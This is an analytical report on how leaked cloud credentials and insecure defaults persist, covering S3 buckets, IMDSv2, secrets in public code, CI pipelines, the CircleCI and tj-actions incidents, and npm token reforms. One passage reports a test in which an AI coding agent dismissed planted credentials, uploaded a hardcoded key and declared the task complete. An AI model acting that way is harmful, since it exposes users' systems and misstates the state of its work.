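The sample behind these rates overrepresents slow owners because it excludes those who had promptly revoked a leaked secret before the researchers looked. The study also had no comparison group of owners who received no email. Some of the 95 might have acted anyway, since five other owners fixed their leaks before anyone contacted them. Some of the 65 who did nothing may never have seen the message, or may have gone out of business.

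### How far the new default reached

Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring, publishes a yearly survey of its customers' settings. In October 2022, a public access block covered 52% of their Amazon S3 buckets. A year later it covered 72%, according to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2023). The 2024 edition gives 73% for 2023 and 79% for 2024. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) describes adoption as "plateauing" and notes that Amazon's default block doesn't cover buckets created before April 2023. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) has no figure for these blocks.

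The share of buckets not covered by the block fell from 48% to 28% between 2022 and 2023. If every new bucket had the block and nobody changed an old one, the total number of buckets would have had to grow by 71% in a year to produce that fall. That seems like a lot, especially since the full default was in force for only about half of that time. Many customers had probably turned on the block for buckets they already had, which takes one setting for a whole account. The fall from 27% to 21% the following year needs growth of only 29%, so the default could account for most or all of it.

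Coverage has levelled off at around four-fifths, which suggests that old buckets disappear very slowly or that some customers remove the block from new ones. If old buckets disappeared at a steady rate, coverage would keep climbing toward 100%. Companies have little reason to delete a bucket, since storage is cheap and something might still depend on it.

Datadog found that the share of S3 buckets open to the public barely changed as the block's coverage grew, from 1.5% in 2023 to 1.48% in 2024. The block had spread mainly to buckets that were already private. It protects those buckets from later mistakes, but it didn't visibly reduce the existing stock of public ones. If the total number of buckets grew over that year, the number of public ones probably grew too.

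The 1.5% figure is also probably too low for AWS as a whole. In 2023 Datadog counted a bucket as public only if a bucket policy opened it, so it missed buckets opened with an ACL. Datadog also says its sample probably skews toward well-run organizations, because the organizations in it pay for a security product. The figure therefore can't be compared with the 14.2% from 2018, which came from buckets that strangers could find by guessing.

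On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the share of public storage containers fell from 5% to 2.6% between the same two surveys. Microsoft began blocking public access by default on new storage accounts in November 2023, and Datadog attributes much of the drop to this change. The addition of new private containers could also explain part of the drop. If enough were added to double the total, the share would halve even if every old public container stayed open.

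### Capital One and the metadata service

Datadog's figures for rented servers separate new from old more clearly. AWS rents out virtual servers, called instances, through its EC2 service. A program on an instance can ask the instance metadata service for facts about the server and, as Datadog Security Labs explains, for temporary credentials that carry the instance's permissions. The original version required only a plain web request from inside the server, so an attacker could trick a web application into making the request and passing back the answer, a technique known as server-side request forgery.

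In 2019 an intruder did this to the US bank Capital One and used the credentials to copy data on about 106 million people from S3 buckets. The buckets didn't have to be public, because the server had permission to read them. In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, fined Capital One $80 million for moving systems to the cloud without first assessing the risks effectively. Capital One bore the fine, although the attack also depended on how Amazon had designed its metadata service.

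According to Datadog's *State of AWS Security*, Senator Ron Wyden raised the matter with Amazon, and AWS released a second version of the service, IMDSv2, before the end of 2019. It requires a program to obtain a session token and send it with each request, which most applications can't be tricked into doing. But the old version stayed available unless the customer enforced the new one. The table shows the share of instances in Datadog's surveys where customers had enforced IMDSv2.

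| Survey | All instances | Launched in recent weeks | More than a year old | Had used only IMDSv2 for two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7% | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 21% | 31% | 13% | 73% |
| 2024 | 32% | 42% | 10% | 70% |
| 2025 | about half | – | – | – |

Progress came mainly through new servers. Amazon made IMDSv2 enforcement the default in Amazon Linux 2023, a popular version of its operating system, and in March 2024 it let customers enforce IMDSv2 for all future instances in a region. Enforcement among recently launched instances rose by 11 percentage points in a year, while among instances more than a year old it fell from 13% to 10%. Servers have an advantage over buckets because companies replace servers regularly and the replacements pick up the new settings.

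The last column suggests that some of the debt would have taken little work to remove. In 2024, 70% of instances had used only the new version for two weeks, but just 32% enforced it. Customers could apparently have switched off the old version on about 38% of all instances without breaking anything. Two weeks of logs could miss a program that runs once a month, so a careful administrator would check for longer. Even so, effort alone can't explain the delay. Someone also had to learn that the setting existed and take responsibility for changing it on a server that was working well.

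The 2026 edition has no figure for IMDSv2 enforcement either, but it warns that autonomous AI agents can now combine exposed metadata services with overly broad credentials and old secrets in intrusions that last several days. An old server still running the old metadata service may therefore be a bigger liability than when its owner last checked it.

### Whose job it is to close a bucket

Amazon says customers are responsible for what they make public, and stresses that buckets "have always been private by default." TechTarget agreed that the leaks weren't Amazon's fault. When El Yadmani and colleagues couldn't identify the owners of 50 leaked secrets, they reported the secrets to the cloud providers. Only Amazon answered, and it repeated that fixing such problems was up to the customer.

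There is a good argument for leaving these fixes to customers. Only the owner knows whether a bucket is supposed to be public, and a provider that closed every public bucket would take down many websites. Revoking a customer's key without warning could be worse, since it might stop a payment system or a hospital's software.

The researchers mostly ask for less drastic changes. Continella and colleagues want stricter defaults and automatic warnings about likely mistakes, such as uploading a private key to a public bucket. Cable and colleagues urge Amazon to simplify its permissions or give customers better tools for finding errors. Their decoy buckets are the strongest evidence for this, because Amazon could see from the first day that the buckets were open but took four months to say so.

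Amazon is also often the only party that can reach the owner, because a bucket's name seldom identifies who owns it. In 2018 Continella and colleagues had no way to contact the owners of the buckets they had found, so they gave their results to Amazon, which notified the affected customers. Outside volunteers can reach some owners, but El Yadmani and colleagues couldn't identify the owners of 50 of the 215 secrets they found.

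The researchers have the better case, at least on defaults and warnings. S3 buckets start out private, but that didn't prevent the leaks of 2017, and Amazon later concluded that new buckets needed a second barrier, a block on public access. It could probably have gone further without much disruption. Amazon could have turned on the block for existing buckets that nobody had opened to the public. That wouldn't have taken down any working websites, though it might have broken some scripts that publish files later. For buckets that were already public, Amazon could have set a date after which owners had to confirm that they wanted them open.

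El Yadmani and colleagues report that Google planned to start disabling customers' leaked Google Cloud keys by default in June 2024, wherever they were found. This ends the exposure at some risk of breaking a customer's system, a tradeoff that many owners in their study had avoided.

Instead, Amazon now lets a company block public access across all its accounts with a single policy, according to AWS. Tafani-Dereeper also recommends an organization-wide rule that blocks anonymous requests to every bucket, old or new, regardless of its own permissions. In Datadog's 2026 survey, 47% of organizations restricted access by account or network in the policies of individual buckets, but only 0.4% did so with an organization-wide rule of this kind.

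## Passwords and keys left in public code

Far more credentials leak through public source code than through open buckets. In 2025, developers added 28.65 million new passwords, keys and tokens to public code on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding and managing leaked secrets, also rechecks keys it found years ago, and most of them still work.

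### How a key gets into code

A program that takes payments has to identify itself to the payment company, usually with an API key, a long string of characters that the company issues. Pasting the key into the code is the quickest way to make the program work. Keeping the key in a vault, an encrypted store from which the program fetches it when needed, is safer but takes more setup. Dwayne McDaniel of GitGuardian says in SE Radio's *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management* (2026) that the harder a company makes the process for its developers, the more likely they are to paste keys into code.

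A key left in code becomes public when someone publishes the code, often because they forgot the key was there. Sometimes their tools publish it automatically. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) examined about ten million websites and found 1,748 working keys to 14 services. Of the 40 owners who explained their leaks, eight traced them to the tool that packages a site's code for visitors' browsers, which had copied private settings into the package. A scan of the original code can miss such a leak.

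*Pushed by Accident* (2022) surveyed 109 developers about leaked secrets. About 30% had encountered a leak, according to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026).

In November 2025, a contractor for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created a public repository (a project folder with its full history) on GitHub named "Private-CISA." One file, "importantAWStokens," held administrator credentials for three of the agency's Amazon cloud servers. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the contractor had switched off GitHub's default block on publishing secrets. The repository stayed public for six months and went offline soon after outsiders alerted CISA in May 2026, but the Amazon keys worked for another 48 hours. *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported* (2026) reports that other tokens still worked on May 21 and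 that such a leak involves half a dozen vendors, each with its own way of revoking a key.

### Why deleting the key does not help

Most programmers track their work with Git, which records each set of changes as a commit. When a programmer deletes a key, the new commit no longer contains it, but older commits still do, and anyone with access to the repository can read them.

Many developers who notice a leak delete the secret without revoking it. In *Leaked and Still Live*, Truffle Security, which sells secret-scanning software, reports finding 22,000 working secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket, two rivals of GitHub, in fall 2025. It notified the users and the companies that had issued the keys, but 80.9% of the secrets still worked six months later. Nearly 64% of the developers had not attempted a fix. In 33% of the repositories with live secrets, someone had only overwritten the file. In another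 2.3% of cases, the repository had been deleted or made private, which can leave the owner unsure which key to revoke. Even the 0.9% who rewrote the project's history didn't fully remove the secret, because the site still showed the old commit to anyone who had its identifier.

Deleting a leaked key usually comes too late. Truffle Security published decoy Amazon keys on GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. The GitHub key drew 43 attempts to use it within an hour, the GitLab key drew two, and the Bitbucket key drew none in 48 hours. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, saw an attacker find and use keys within five minutes of their appearance on GitHub. Copies also spread to sites the owner may never have heard of. In Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026), the largest source of leaked Amazon keys was Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models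 and data, where people upload snapshots of public code for training.

*What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* (2022) collects advice from practitioners, who revoke a leaked key before cleaning up the code's history because revoking it makes every copy useless at once.

### The same keys, tested again

In January 2025, GitGuardian retested the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and nearly 70% still worked. A year later, over 64% still worked. GitGuardian also gives figures for later leaks. The ages in the table assume it tested all four groups in January 2026.

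| Year of leak | Age at the test | Still valid |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 to 4 years | 64% |
| 2023 | 2 to 3 years | 66% |
| 2024 | 1 to 2 years | 70% |
| 2025 | Up to 1 year | 77% |

A fall from 70% to 64% means that about 9% of the 2022 keys that still worked stopped working during the year. If that rate holds, the keys still working have a half-life of ln 2 / ln(70/64), or 7.7 years. It may be somewhat longer, since GitGuardian reports the figures as "nearly 70%" and "over 64%." At least half of all the 2022 keys would still work until late 2028, about six years after the leaks.

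Leaked keys stop working much faster at first. Those leaked in 2025 were about six months old on average when tested, and 23% had already stopped working. At that pace, half would stop working in about 15 months. The pace then slows, as it does for the software flaws in Veracode's data.

There is also a small sign of improvement. Nearly 70% of the keys leaked in 2022 still worked two to three years later, compared with 66% of those leaked in 2023. But people may have leaked different kinds of keys in the two years, so this isn't strong evidence that owners have become more careful.

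GitGuardian's sample, like the one in the study of secrets in buckets, misses keys that their owners revoked before the first check. It also leaves out secrets that GitGuardian cannot test automatically, such as a password to a company's own system. GitGuardian says 46% of critical secrets are of this kind, and nobody knows how long they last. Some of the keys that work open only test accounts. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in showing that companies are bad at fixing leaks, so independent evidence is useful.

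The keys that Demir and colleagues found on websites had been public for an average of 12 months. Two weeks after the researchers emailed the owners, the number of exposed keys had fallen by 50%, but the number of working keys had fallen by only 26%. After almost six months, 44% of the keys that had worked at the start no longer did, the same share that El Yadmani and colleagues found after five months for secrets in buckets. Neither study had a comparison group. Still, two academic teams looking in different places found that most owners had not revoked the key months after being told about it, which makes GitGuardian's figures believable.

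### Why owners leave keys working

As with the keys in buckets, owners who revoke a key risk breaking systems that still use it. GitGuardian describes keys that people have copied into several repositories, build systems and packaged software, and shared with outside vendors. Many teams therefore do nothing. Demir and colleagues found that the 50,000 most popular websites revoked keys less often than moderately popular sites, possibly because they use one key in many places. The least popular sites also revoked keys less often, perhaps because they lacked the staff or expertise.

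Often no one is responsible for an exposed key. One website owner told Demir and colleagues that a former developer had exposed the credentials and that the company had built its current platform from a copy of the old code. Truffle notes that the developer who leaked a token may not have permission to revoke it. Warnings can also fail to reach anyone. Demir and colleagues found that 58% of the emails they sent bounced.

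Other owners believe, sometimes wrongly, that their key is harmless. A developer of radio transmitter firmware that many drone and toy makers use first told the researchers that an exposed key could only read public code. The developer then checked, found that the key gave full control of the repositories, and promptly revoked it. Another respondent had disguised the keys so that scanning tools wouldn't flag them.

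Most of these problems would matter less if keys expired, but API keys generally don't unless somebody sets an expiration date. In Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later*, a security leader at a Fortune 500 company said the company aimed to replace secrets every year but struggled to enforce this, and some had not changed for years.

Datadog's surveys of its customers show how old cloud keys get. The surveys cover keys that companies still use or have forgotten, most of which have presumably never leaked. The table combines figures from Datadog (2025) and Datadog's 2026 survey. The 2026 shares for keys over a year old come from subtracting the shares of newer keys from 100%.

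| Share of accounts with an active key | Amazon (AWS) | Google Cloud | Microsoft Entra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a year old, 2025 | 59% | 55% | 40% |
| Over a year old, 2026 | 57% | 59% | 34% |
| Over three years old, 2023 | 20% | about 17% | – |
| Over three years old, 2026 | 30% | about 29% | about 13% |

On AWS, the share of accounts with a key over a year old has hardly changed, but the share with one over three years old has risen by half. Companies keep creating keys and leave many of the old ones in place. They could safely remove quite a few, since Datadog found in 2024 that over half of the AWS users with a key more than a year old had credentials that nobody had used for 90 days. Microsoft's cloud AI service also creates long-lived keys by default with each new resource, and 97% of the organizations that use it leave this setting unchanged.

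Some owners have little reason to care about a leaked key. In August 2026, Truffle Security retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys that had worked when it first found them, and 88% still worked. Among the accounts whose spending Truffle could read, the median for July was three cents, which suggests abandoned experiments. The median age was five years among the 2,903 working keys whose creation dates Truffle could determine. Keys that nobody revokes have more time to be found, so the typical leaked key probably has a shorter life than those in this sample. Truffle published the study to launch a product for analyzing leaked keys.

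The same set included 768 keys that gave full control of a company's account. When a key like that leads to a breach, much of the harm can fall on people who had no say in how the company stored the key. Demir and colleagues recount that in 2016, attackers used an AWS key from code on GitHub to reach the private data of 57 million Uber users.

### When the issuer acts

The company that issued a key can disable it without waiting for the owner. GitHub makes this easier through a partner program, in which issuers register the format of their keys and GitHub scans every public commit for matches. Some issuers then disable the key automatically, and others only notify the owner.

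Truffle found that AWS keys leaked on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those leaked on GitLab and Bitbucket. Two test leaks show part of the reason. Xebia's *What happens when you leak AWS credentials* reports that AWS restricted a key published on GitHub after 67 seconds and sent a warning email within another minute. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* describes the same test on GitLab, where neither GitLab nor AWS had reacted a week later.

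The partner program is probably not the only cause of the fourfold difference. Thieves also watch GitHub more closely, and a large bill for stolen computing time can alert owners to a leaked key. Users of the three sites may also differ in how carefully they manage their keys.

AWS attaches a "quarantine" policy to the leaked key that forbids some actions, but leaves it to the owner to revoke the key. Unit 42 found that the policy limited what an attacker could do. But in Truffle's August test, 929 keys carried the policy and still worked, 112 of them with a version that AWS stopped applying in 2023. According to The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*, AWS wants to limit fraud without affecting customers' existing systems. Corey Quinn, a cloud-cost specialist, objects that an intruder with a quarantined key can still run commands on servers and switch off the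 account's activity log. AWS has therefore known for at least three years that some of these keys were public, and has left them working to avoid disrupting customers' systems.

A website's certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site, and it depends on a private key that the site must keep secret. In *Private Key Leaks*, Ferry and Valadon (2026) matched 945,560 leaked private keys against Google's records of certificates and found 2,622 certificates that were still valid. Only 80 of the certificates in the study had been revoked. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organizations, and fewer than 10% responded. After three weeks it turned to the certificate authorities, which issue certificates and have to act when a key leaks. It reported 2,200 certificates to them, and they revoked most within 48 hours, according to GitGuardian's *Certificates Exposed*.

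The certificate authorities had less choice than AWS about how to respond. Böck's *Leaked Private Keys and Revocations Based on Fake Private Keys* explains that industry rules give them 24 hours to revoke a certificate once they know its key has leaked. GitGuardian also gave them proof of each leak by signing its request with the leaked key.

Certificates expire as well. Boneff, Ferry and colleagues found that in January 2026, 84 of the 2,622 certificates (3%) were still valid and 18.5% appeared in a database of revoked certificates. Many of the others had presumably expired. Expiry helps only if the owner also changes the private key, and the researchers warn that keeping the same key makes leaks worse. About a fifth of the certificates valid in September 2025 had been exposed for more than two years.

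Differences between services in the study by Demir and colleagues are harder to interpret. Within two weeks of the emails, 55% of the AWS keys had stopped working, but only one key for the messaging service Telegram and one for the link-shortening service Bitly had. The issuers' policies could explain this, but owners may also see a leaked Bitly key as less urgent than one that opens their cloud account.

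Automatic revocation also can't cover every leaked secret. About 45% of the secrets GitGuardian found in 2025 had no recognizable format linking them to a particular service. If a company leaks a database password it set itself, there may be no outside issuer to notify.

### Blocking keys before upload

GitHub also tries to stop keys from becoming public with push protection, which checks code as a developer uploads it and refuses the upload if it recognizes a key. If this works, nobody has to find the copies or risk breaking a system. The developer can override the refusal, as the CISA contractor did.

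There is no good before-and-after measurement of how many leaks blocking prevents. GitGuardian partly credits it for the steady number of secrets per repository. The company's totals imply about 15.7 secrets per 1,000 public commits in 2024 and 14.8 in 2025, which is at most a slight improvement. Keys with a recognizable format rose from 46% to 55% of leaks, when their share should have fallen if blocking were very effective. However, GitGuardian also started recognizing more formats that year.

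Blocking works less well for new services, because GitHub first has to learn their key formats. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys in 2025 for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Leaks of AI service keys overall rose by 81%, compared with 34% for all secrets. Much of that increase must come from more people using these services, so it doesn't show how many leaks blocking would have prevented.

Total leaks keep rising because people publish more code. GitGuardian counted 11 million new secrets in 2021 and 28.65 million in 2025, and public commits grew by 43% in 2025. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that such a count is a vendor's measurement and that a detected secret may never have worked. A stricter filter has since reduced GitGuardian's total for 2024 from the 23.8 million reported in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) to about 21 million.

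### Do AI coding agents leak more keys?

GitGuardian found that commits naming Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2% over 2025, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. The 1.5% figure matches the total number of secrets divided by the number of commits, so it seems to be the number of secrets per 100 commits, not the share of commits with a leak.

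In the monthly figures, the rate for Claude Code peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people working without it. These figures don't fit the yearly average of 32 per 1,000, which cannot be higher than the worst month's rate. GitGuardian must have calculated the two differently or made a mistake. Either way, the doubled rate is a poor guide to the agent's performance by the end of the year.

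Part of the gap may have come from commit size. From April, commits made with Claude Code had about twice as many lines as others, so the number of secrets per line may have been similar. That difference had also disappeared by the end of the year. GitGuardian links the improvement to a new model that Anthropic released in September, but the timing alone doesn't show how much was due to the model and how much to changes in who used it and how.

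McDaniel calls the evidence inconclusive. He suspects the problem lies with people who let the agent commit code without reviewing it themselves. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents on long computer tasks, gives an example of what can go wrong. The agent had to finish a healthcare project and upload the code. It opened a file of planted credentials, identified them as AWS credentials and dismissed them as "not relevant." Later it saw another key written directly into a code file. It uploaded that file with the rest, checked that everything had arrived and treated the task as complete.

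## Tokens in software build pipelines

Developers who keep keys out of their code still have to give them to the systems that release it. Many store them in a build pipeline (often called CI, for continuous integration). When a developer uploads a change, the pipeline automatically starts a fresh virtual machine, fetches the code, tests and packages it, and may publish a new version. The pipeline might hold one token for the code repository, another for the site that distributes the package, and a key to the company's cloud account. A thief with all three could read the company's data and send malicious code to everyone who installs the product.

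### How one component can read every secret

GitHub introduced its pipeline service, GitHub Actions, in 2018. A developer lists the pipeline's steps in a file called a workflow, and usually uses free components written by other people for some of them. One line in the file makes GitHub download and run a component.

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) found that GitHub decrypted all the secrets named in a workflow and put them in a file that every step could read. A component meant only to check spelling could therefore copy the token for publishing the package, even if the developer had passed that token to a different step. The researchers built a component that did this. Of the five pipeline services they compared, only GitLab's limited each secret to the steps the developer had chosen.

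A component can also become dangerous after a developer has checked it. Workflows usually refer to a component by a version label such as "v2," which the component's owner can move to different code at any time. Developers can prevent this by pinning the component to one exact commit. Fewer than 2% of the repositories in the study followed GitHub's advice to pin components, while 97% ran at least one component from a creator GitHub had not verified.

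GitHub also gives each workflow run a temporary token for acting on the workflow's repository. In 2021 this token could read and write everything in the repository by default, so a malicious component could alter the product's code or add its own workflow. Koishybayev and colleagues examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories and judged that 99.8% had more permission than they needed. Only 900 workflows set the token's permissions, and 62% of those limited it to read-only access.

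The 99.8% is the share of workflows that kept the token's default permissions, and the researchers did not test what each workflow needed. They found the repositories by searching for activity by GitHub's automation account between 2019 and July 2021, which favors workflows that write something. Developers also had little time to restrict the token, because that option only became available in April 2021. Even so, a workflow that posts comments does not need permission to change code, so most of these tokens probably gave more access than necessary.

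### A read-only default that skipped older organizations

In April 2021, GitHub introduced an option for administrators to make the workflow token read-only for a whole organization, but the default remained full read and write access (GitHub, 2021). On February 2, 2023, GitHub called that default "too permissive" and switched it to read-only (GitHub, 2023). The change did not affect existing enterprises, organizations or repositories.

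The change also missed some new repositories, because a repository in an organization inherits the organization's setting, and an organization in an enterprise inherits the enterprise's. A company that joined GitHub in 2020 and never touched the setting therefore kept creating repositories with the broad token after the change. Amazon's block on public buckets, which began two months later, also left old buckets as they were, but it covered all new ones.

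GitHub (2023) wrote in June that "a significant number of workflows" still had full write access by default, without needing it. It released a tool that watches a workflow run and recommends the minimum permissions. GitHub gave no figure, and there seems to be no later count of how many older organizations have switched to the new default, so its effect is unknown.

Changing the setting is easy, but somebody first has to find out what the change will break. One organization warned its developers, in a notice titled *Important Update*, that workflows that push code or manage issues might fail after the change unless they listed the permissions they needed.

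### CircleCI asks its customers to replace every secret

CircleCI runs build pipelines for other companies and stores their secrets on its servers. On December 16, 2022, malware infected an engineer's laptop and stole a logged-in session, which let the intruder in without the password or the second login check. On December 22, the intruder copied customers' keys and tokens. CircleCI had encrypted them, but the intruder also took the encryption keys from a running program, according to the company's incident report (CircleCI, 2023).

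A CircleCI customer noticed suspicious activity on December 29. On the evening of January 4, 13 days after the theft, CircleCI told all its customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. How quickly the stolen credentials stopped working depended on who could cancel them.

| Credential | Who had to act | Finished, counting from the public warning |
|---|---|---|
| CircleCI tokens for projects | CircleCI | 1 hour |
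| CircleCI tokens for individuals | CircleCI | 27 hours |
| Tokens for Bitbucket | CircleCI and Bitbucket's owner, Atlassian | 32 hours |
| Tokens for GitHub | CircleCI, with GitHub's help | 53 hours |
| Cloud keys, passwords and other secrets | Each customer | Unknown |

Replacing the GitHub tokens took longer than the table shows, because CircleCI had started on December 31. The Amazon keys in the last row were the hardest, because CircleCI could not cancel a key that a customer had stored with it. It could only ask Amazon to email the owners a list of affected keys. Amazon had sent the emails by January 12.

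In *CircleCI security alert*, the company's technology chief, Zuber (2023), reminded customers to replace each key at the system it opened, not just remove it from CircleCI. Many first had to find out what they had stored. On January 5, CircleCI released a tool for listing secrets, and on March 13 it extended the tool to find ones that its website might not display, such as those belonging to projects since deleted from GitHub. Customers who used only the January list could therefore have missed some.

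The UK's Ministry of Justice, a CircleCI customer, recorded a repair time of 673 hours, or 28 days, in *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023). Teams had set the permissions of their own pipeline accounts, and some of these accounts could read every secret in their part of the ministry's hosting platform. Staff then discovered that teams had shared accounts between projects, so the ministry decided to replace every secret on the platform. It did this in five phases, starting with the accounts named after CircleCI. In one phase, the ministry published instructions for teams to replace their remaining secrets themselves, so some secrets may have lasted longer than 28 days.

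Fewer than five customers had reported misuse of their keys by the time CircleCI published its report in January. That count is a poor guide to how many keys the intruder used, because CircleCI could not see its customers' other systems. Customers did most of the work of replacing keys, though they had no part in the break-in. CircleCI later said it was considering automatic token expiry and warnings about unused secrets, both of which would have left the intruder with less to steal.

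### How many secrets leaked through tj-actions

The component tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a proposed change affects. In *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, an investigation by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, Gil, Hahami and colleagues report that more than 23,000 GitHub repositories used the component. In March 2025 an attacker modified it to expose secrets.

The attack had started in November 2024 with SpotBugs, a free program for finding mistakes in code. From there the attacker reached a component by a group called reviewdog and put malicious code in it for about two hours on March 11. One of tj-actions' own pipelines ran that component, which exposed a token that could write to changed-files. The attacker then pointed all the version labels of changed-files to malicious code. Any pipeline that used a label now ran a program that searched the machine's memory for secrets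 and printed them in the log, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

Gil and colleagues found that the attacker had first targeted the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, but could not use its secrets or publish its packages. Security researchers noticed the wider attack on March 14. The possible damage looked very large, because over 3,000 other components used the reviewdog component directly, according to SecurityWeek, and Palo Alto Networks counted nearly 160,000 dependents at the third level. The security companies Endor Labs and GitGuardian then checked what had actually leaked. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports Endor Labs' count, and GitGuardian published its own.

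| | GitGuardian | Endor Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories that referred to the component | about 14,000 | 5,416 |
| Ran it during the attack | 1,104 runs | 614 repositories |
| Showed signs of the attack | 276 runs | – |
| Leaked secrets | – | 218 repositories |

The 218 repositories are about 1% of the 23,000 that used the component. A project leaked nothing if its pipeline didn't run during those few days, if it ran before the attacker moved the labels, or if the developers had pinned the component to an older commit. Both counts could be too low because they rely on logs that were still public, and owners had already deleted the logs of 256 runs by the time GitGuardian looked.

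GitGuardian tested 603 leaked secrets and could confirm that only about 1% still worked, whereas most of the keys leaked on GitHub in 2022 still worked at least three years later. However, 466 of the 603 secrets (77%) were workflow tokens, which expire when the job ends or within 24 hours, even if the owner ignores the leak. GitGuardian nevertheless takes the 1% figure as a sign that owners cleaned up promptly.

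The other 137 included Amazon keys, personal GitHub tokens and credentials for cloud.gov, a US government hosting service. If all of the roughly six working secrets were in this group, about 4% of the group still worked. That is much better than in the other leaks, and the publicity probably helped. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) told organizations to replace exposed secrets immediately and gave the exact hours to check. GitGuardian does not say when it ran its test, so the figure can't be converted into a half-life. Some secrets may also have worked without GitGuardian being able to confirm it.

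Token expiry also made the attack less useful. As GitGuardian points out, an attacker who prints secrets in thousands of public logs has to collect them afterwards, and most of the workflow tokens had expired by then.

### npm cancels its long-lived tokens

GitHub owns npm, the main registry where programmers download JavaScript packages. On September 14, 2025, it learned of a worm called Shai-Hulud. When a developer installed an infected package, a script ran automatically and searched the computer for credentials. If the script found an npm token, it could publish infected versions of that developer's own packages, which spread the worm to their users. GitHub removed more than 500 packages, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025).

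Tokens for publishing on npm could previously last forever, but a planned change would limit them to seven days. Without a token, package maintainers would have to publish from their own computers with two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity such as a security key, or use "trusted publishing," which needs no stored token.

Maintainers mostly accepted the aim but objected to the work it would require. Socket, a company that sells protection against malicious packages, collected their reactions. A developer at Electron, a toolkit for building desktop programs, said the project would have to move more than 50 packages to the new system, though it had already planned to. Wesley Todd, another maintainer, welcomed the better defaults but complained that anyone who didn't adopt trusted publishing would face the "toil of manually minting a token every week." Todd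 also wanted a way for automated pipelines to use 2FA, which the plan did not include.

Under the rules in GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025), new publishing tokens lasted seven days by default, but maintainers could choose up to 90. GitHub conceded that frequent replacement "can be challenging for automation workflows." It also let existing tokens keep their old expiry dates at first.

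That exemption lasted only a few weeks. On November 5, GitHub shortened the life of existing publishing tokens too, so that any due to expire after February 3, 2026, would expire on that day, according to its *npm security update* (2025). GitHub had also planned to cancel all "classic" tokens, an older type with broad access to an account, on November 19 but did so on December 9, when it also released a command-line tool for managing their replacements. From then on, developers who logged in to npm got a two-hour session instead of a long-lived token, according to *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

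Forced expiry removed existing tokens, whereas the defaults for buckets and workflow tokens had left existing settings in place. After February 3, 2026, less than five months after the worm was discovered, no npm publishing token could be more than 90 days old. npm did not have to persuade each owner to act or wait for old packages to disappear. By contrast, most of the AWS accounts in Datadog's survey had a key over a year old.

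Releases broke when npm cancelled its classic tokens. A CircleCI support page advises customers whose builds failed for this reason to either create a new token at least every 90 days and keep track of it, or adopt trusted publishing. But CircleCI's customers could not use trusted publishing on npm until April 2026, four months after the classic tokens stopped working. Help Net Security's *After Shai-Hulud, GitHub tightens npm publishing security* reports that trusted publishing initially supported only GitHub and GitLab pipelines. npm could cancel the tokens despite these failures because they work only on npm, so it could predict fairly well what would fail. Amazon can't easily predict what would fail if it cancelled a customer's cloud key.

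### The tokens that could skip the second check

A pipeline can't tap a security key, so GitHub let maintainers create tokens that bypass 2FA. Anyone who stole one could publish immediately. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains that, until the summer of 2026, an attacker could also use one to create new tokens or add another maintainer to the package. The 90-day limit on tokens therefore gave less protection than it seemed to, since a thief could create a new token before the stolen one expired.

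GitHub is closing this gap in stages. VPN Central's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* reports that on May 19, 2026, after another wave of worms, npm cancelled every publishing token that bypassed 2FA, and some automated releases failed until maintainers replaced their tokens. Maintainers could still create new tokens that bypassed 2FA, but on July 31 GitHub stopped these tokens from managing accounts, packages and other tokens. Around January 2027, it plans to stop them from publishing directly.

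After that, a pipeline with such a token will only be able to submit a new version for approval, and a maintainer will have to confirm it with 2FA. GitHub introduced this "staged publishing" as an option in May 2026. It largely answers Todd's complaint, because the pipeline prepares the release and a person provides the second check. However, somebody has to be available for every release, and a maintainer who approves dozens a month may stop looking closely.

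### How trusted publishing works

PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, pioneered trusted publishing in April 2023. RubyGems followed in December 2023, then crates.io and npm in July 2025 and NuGet that September. The system uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service vouch for an identity to another. On npm, a release from GitHub works as follows:

1. The maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may publish the package.
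2. When that workflow runs, it asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a signed statement of which repository and workflow the run belongs to, and it is valid only briefly.
3. The build machine sends the statement to npm.
4. npm checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with the maintainer's instructions.
5. If they match, npm lets this run publish this package, using a token that soon expires.

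The project no longer has a publishing token that someone could copy from a laptop, an old log or CircleCI's database. A short-lived token stolen a day later is useless. npm also attaches a provenance record, which GitHub (2025) describes as cryptographic proof of the package's source and build environment.

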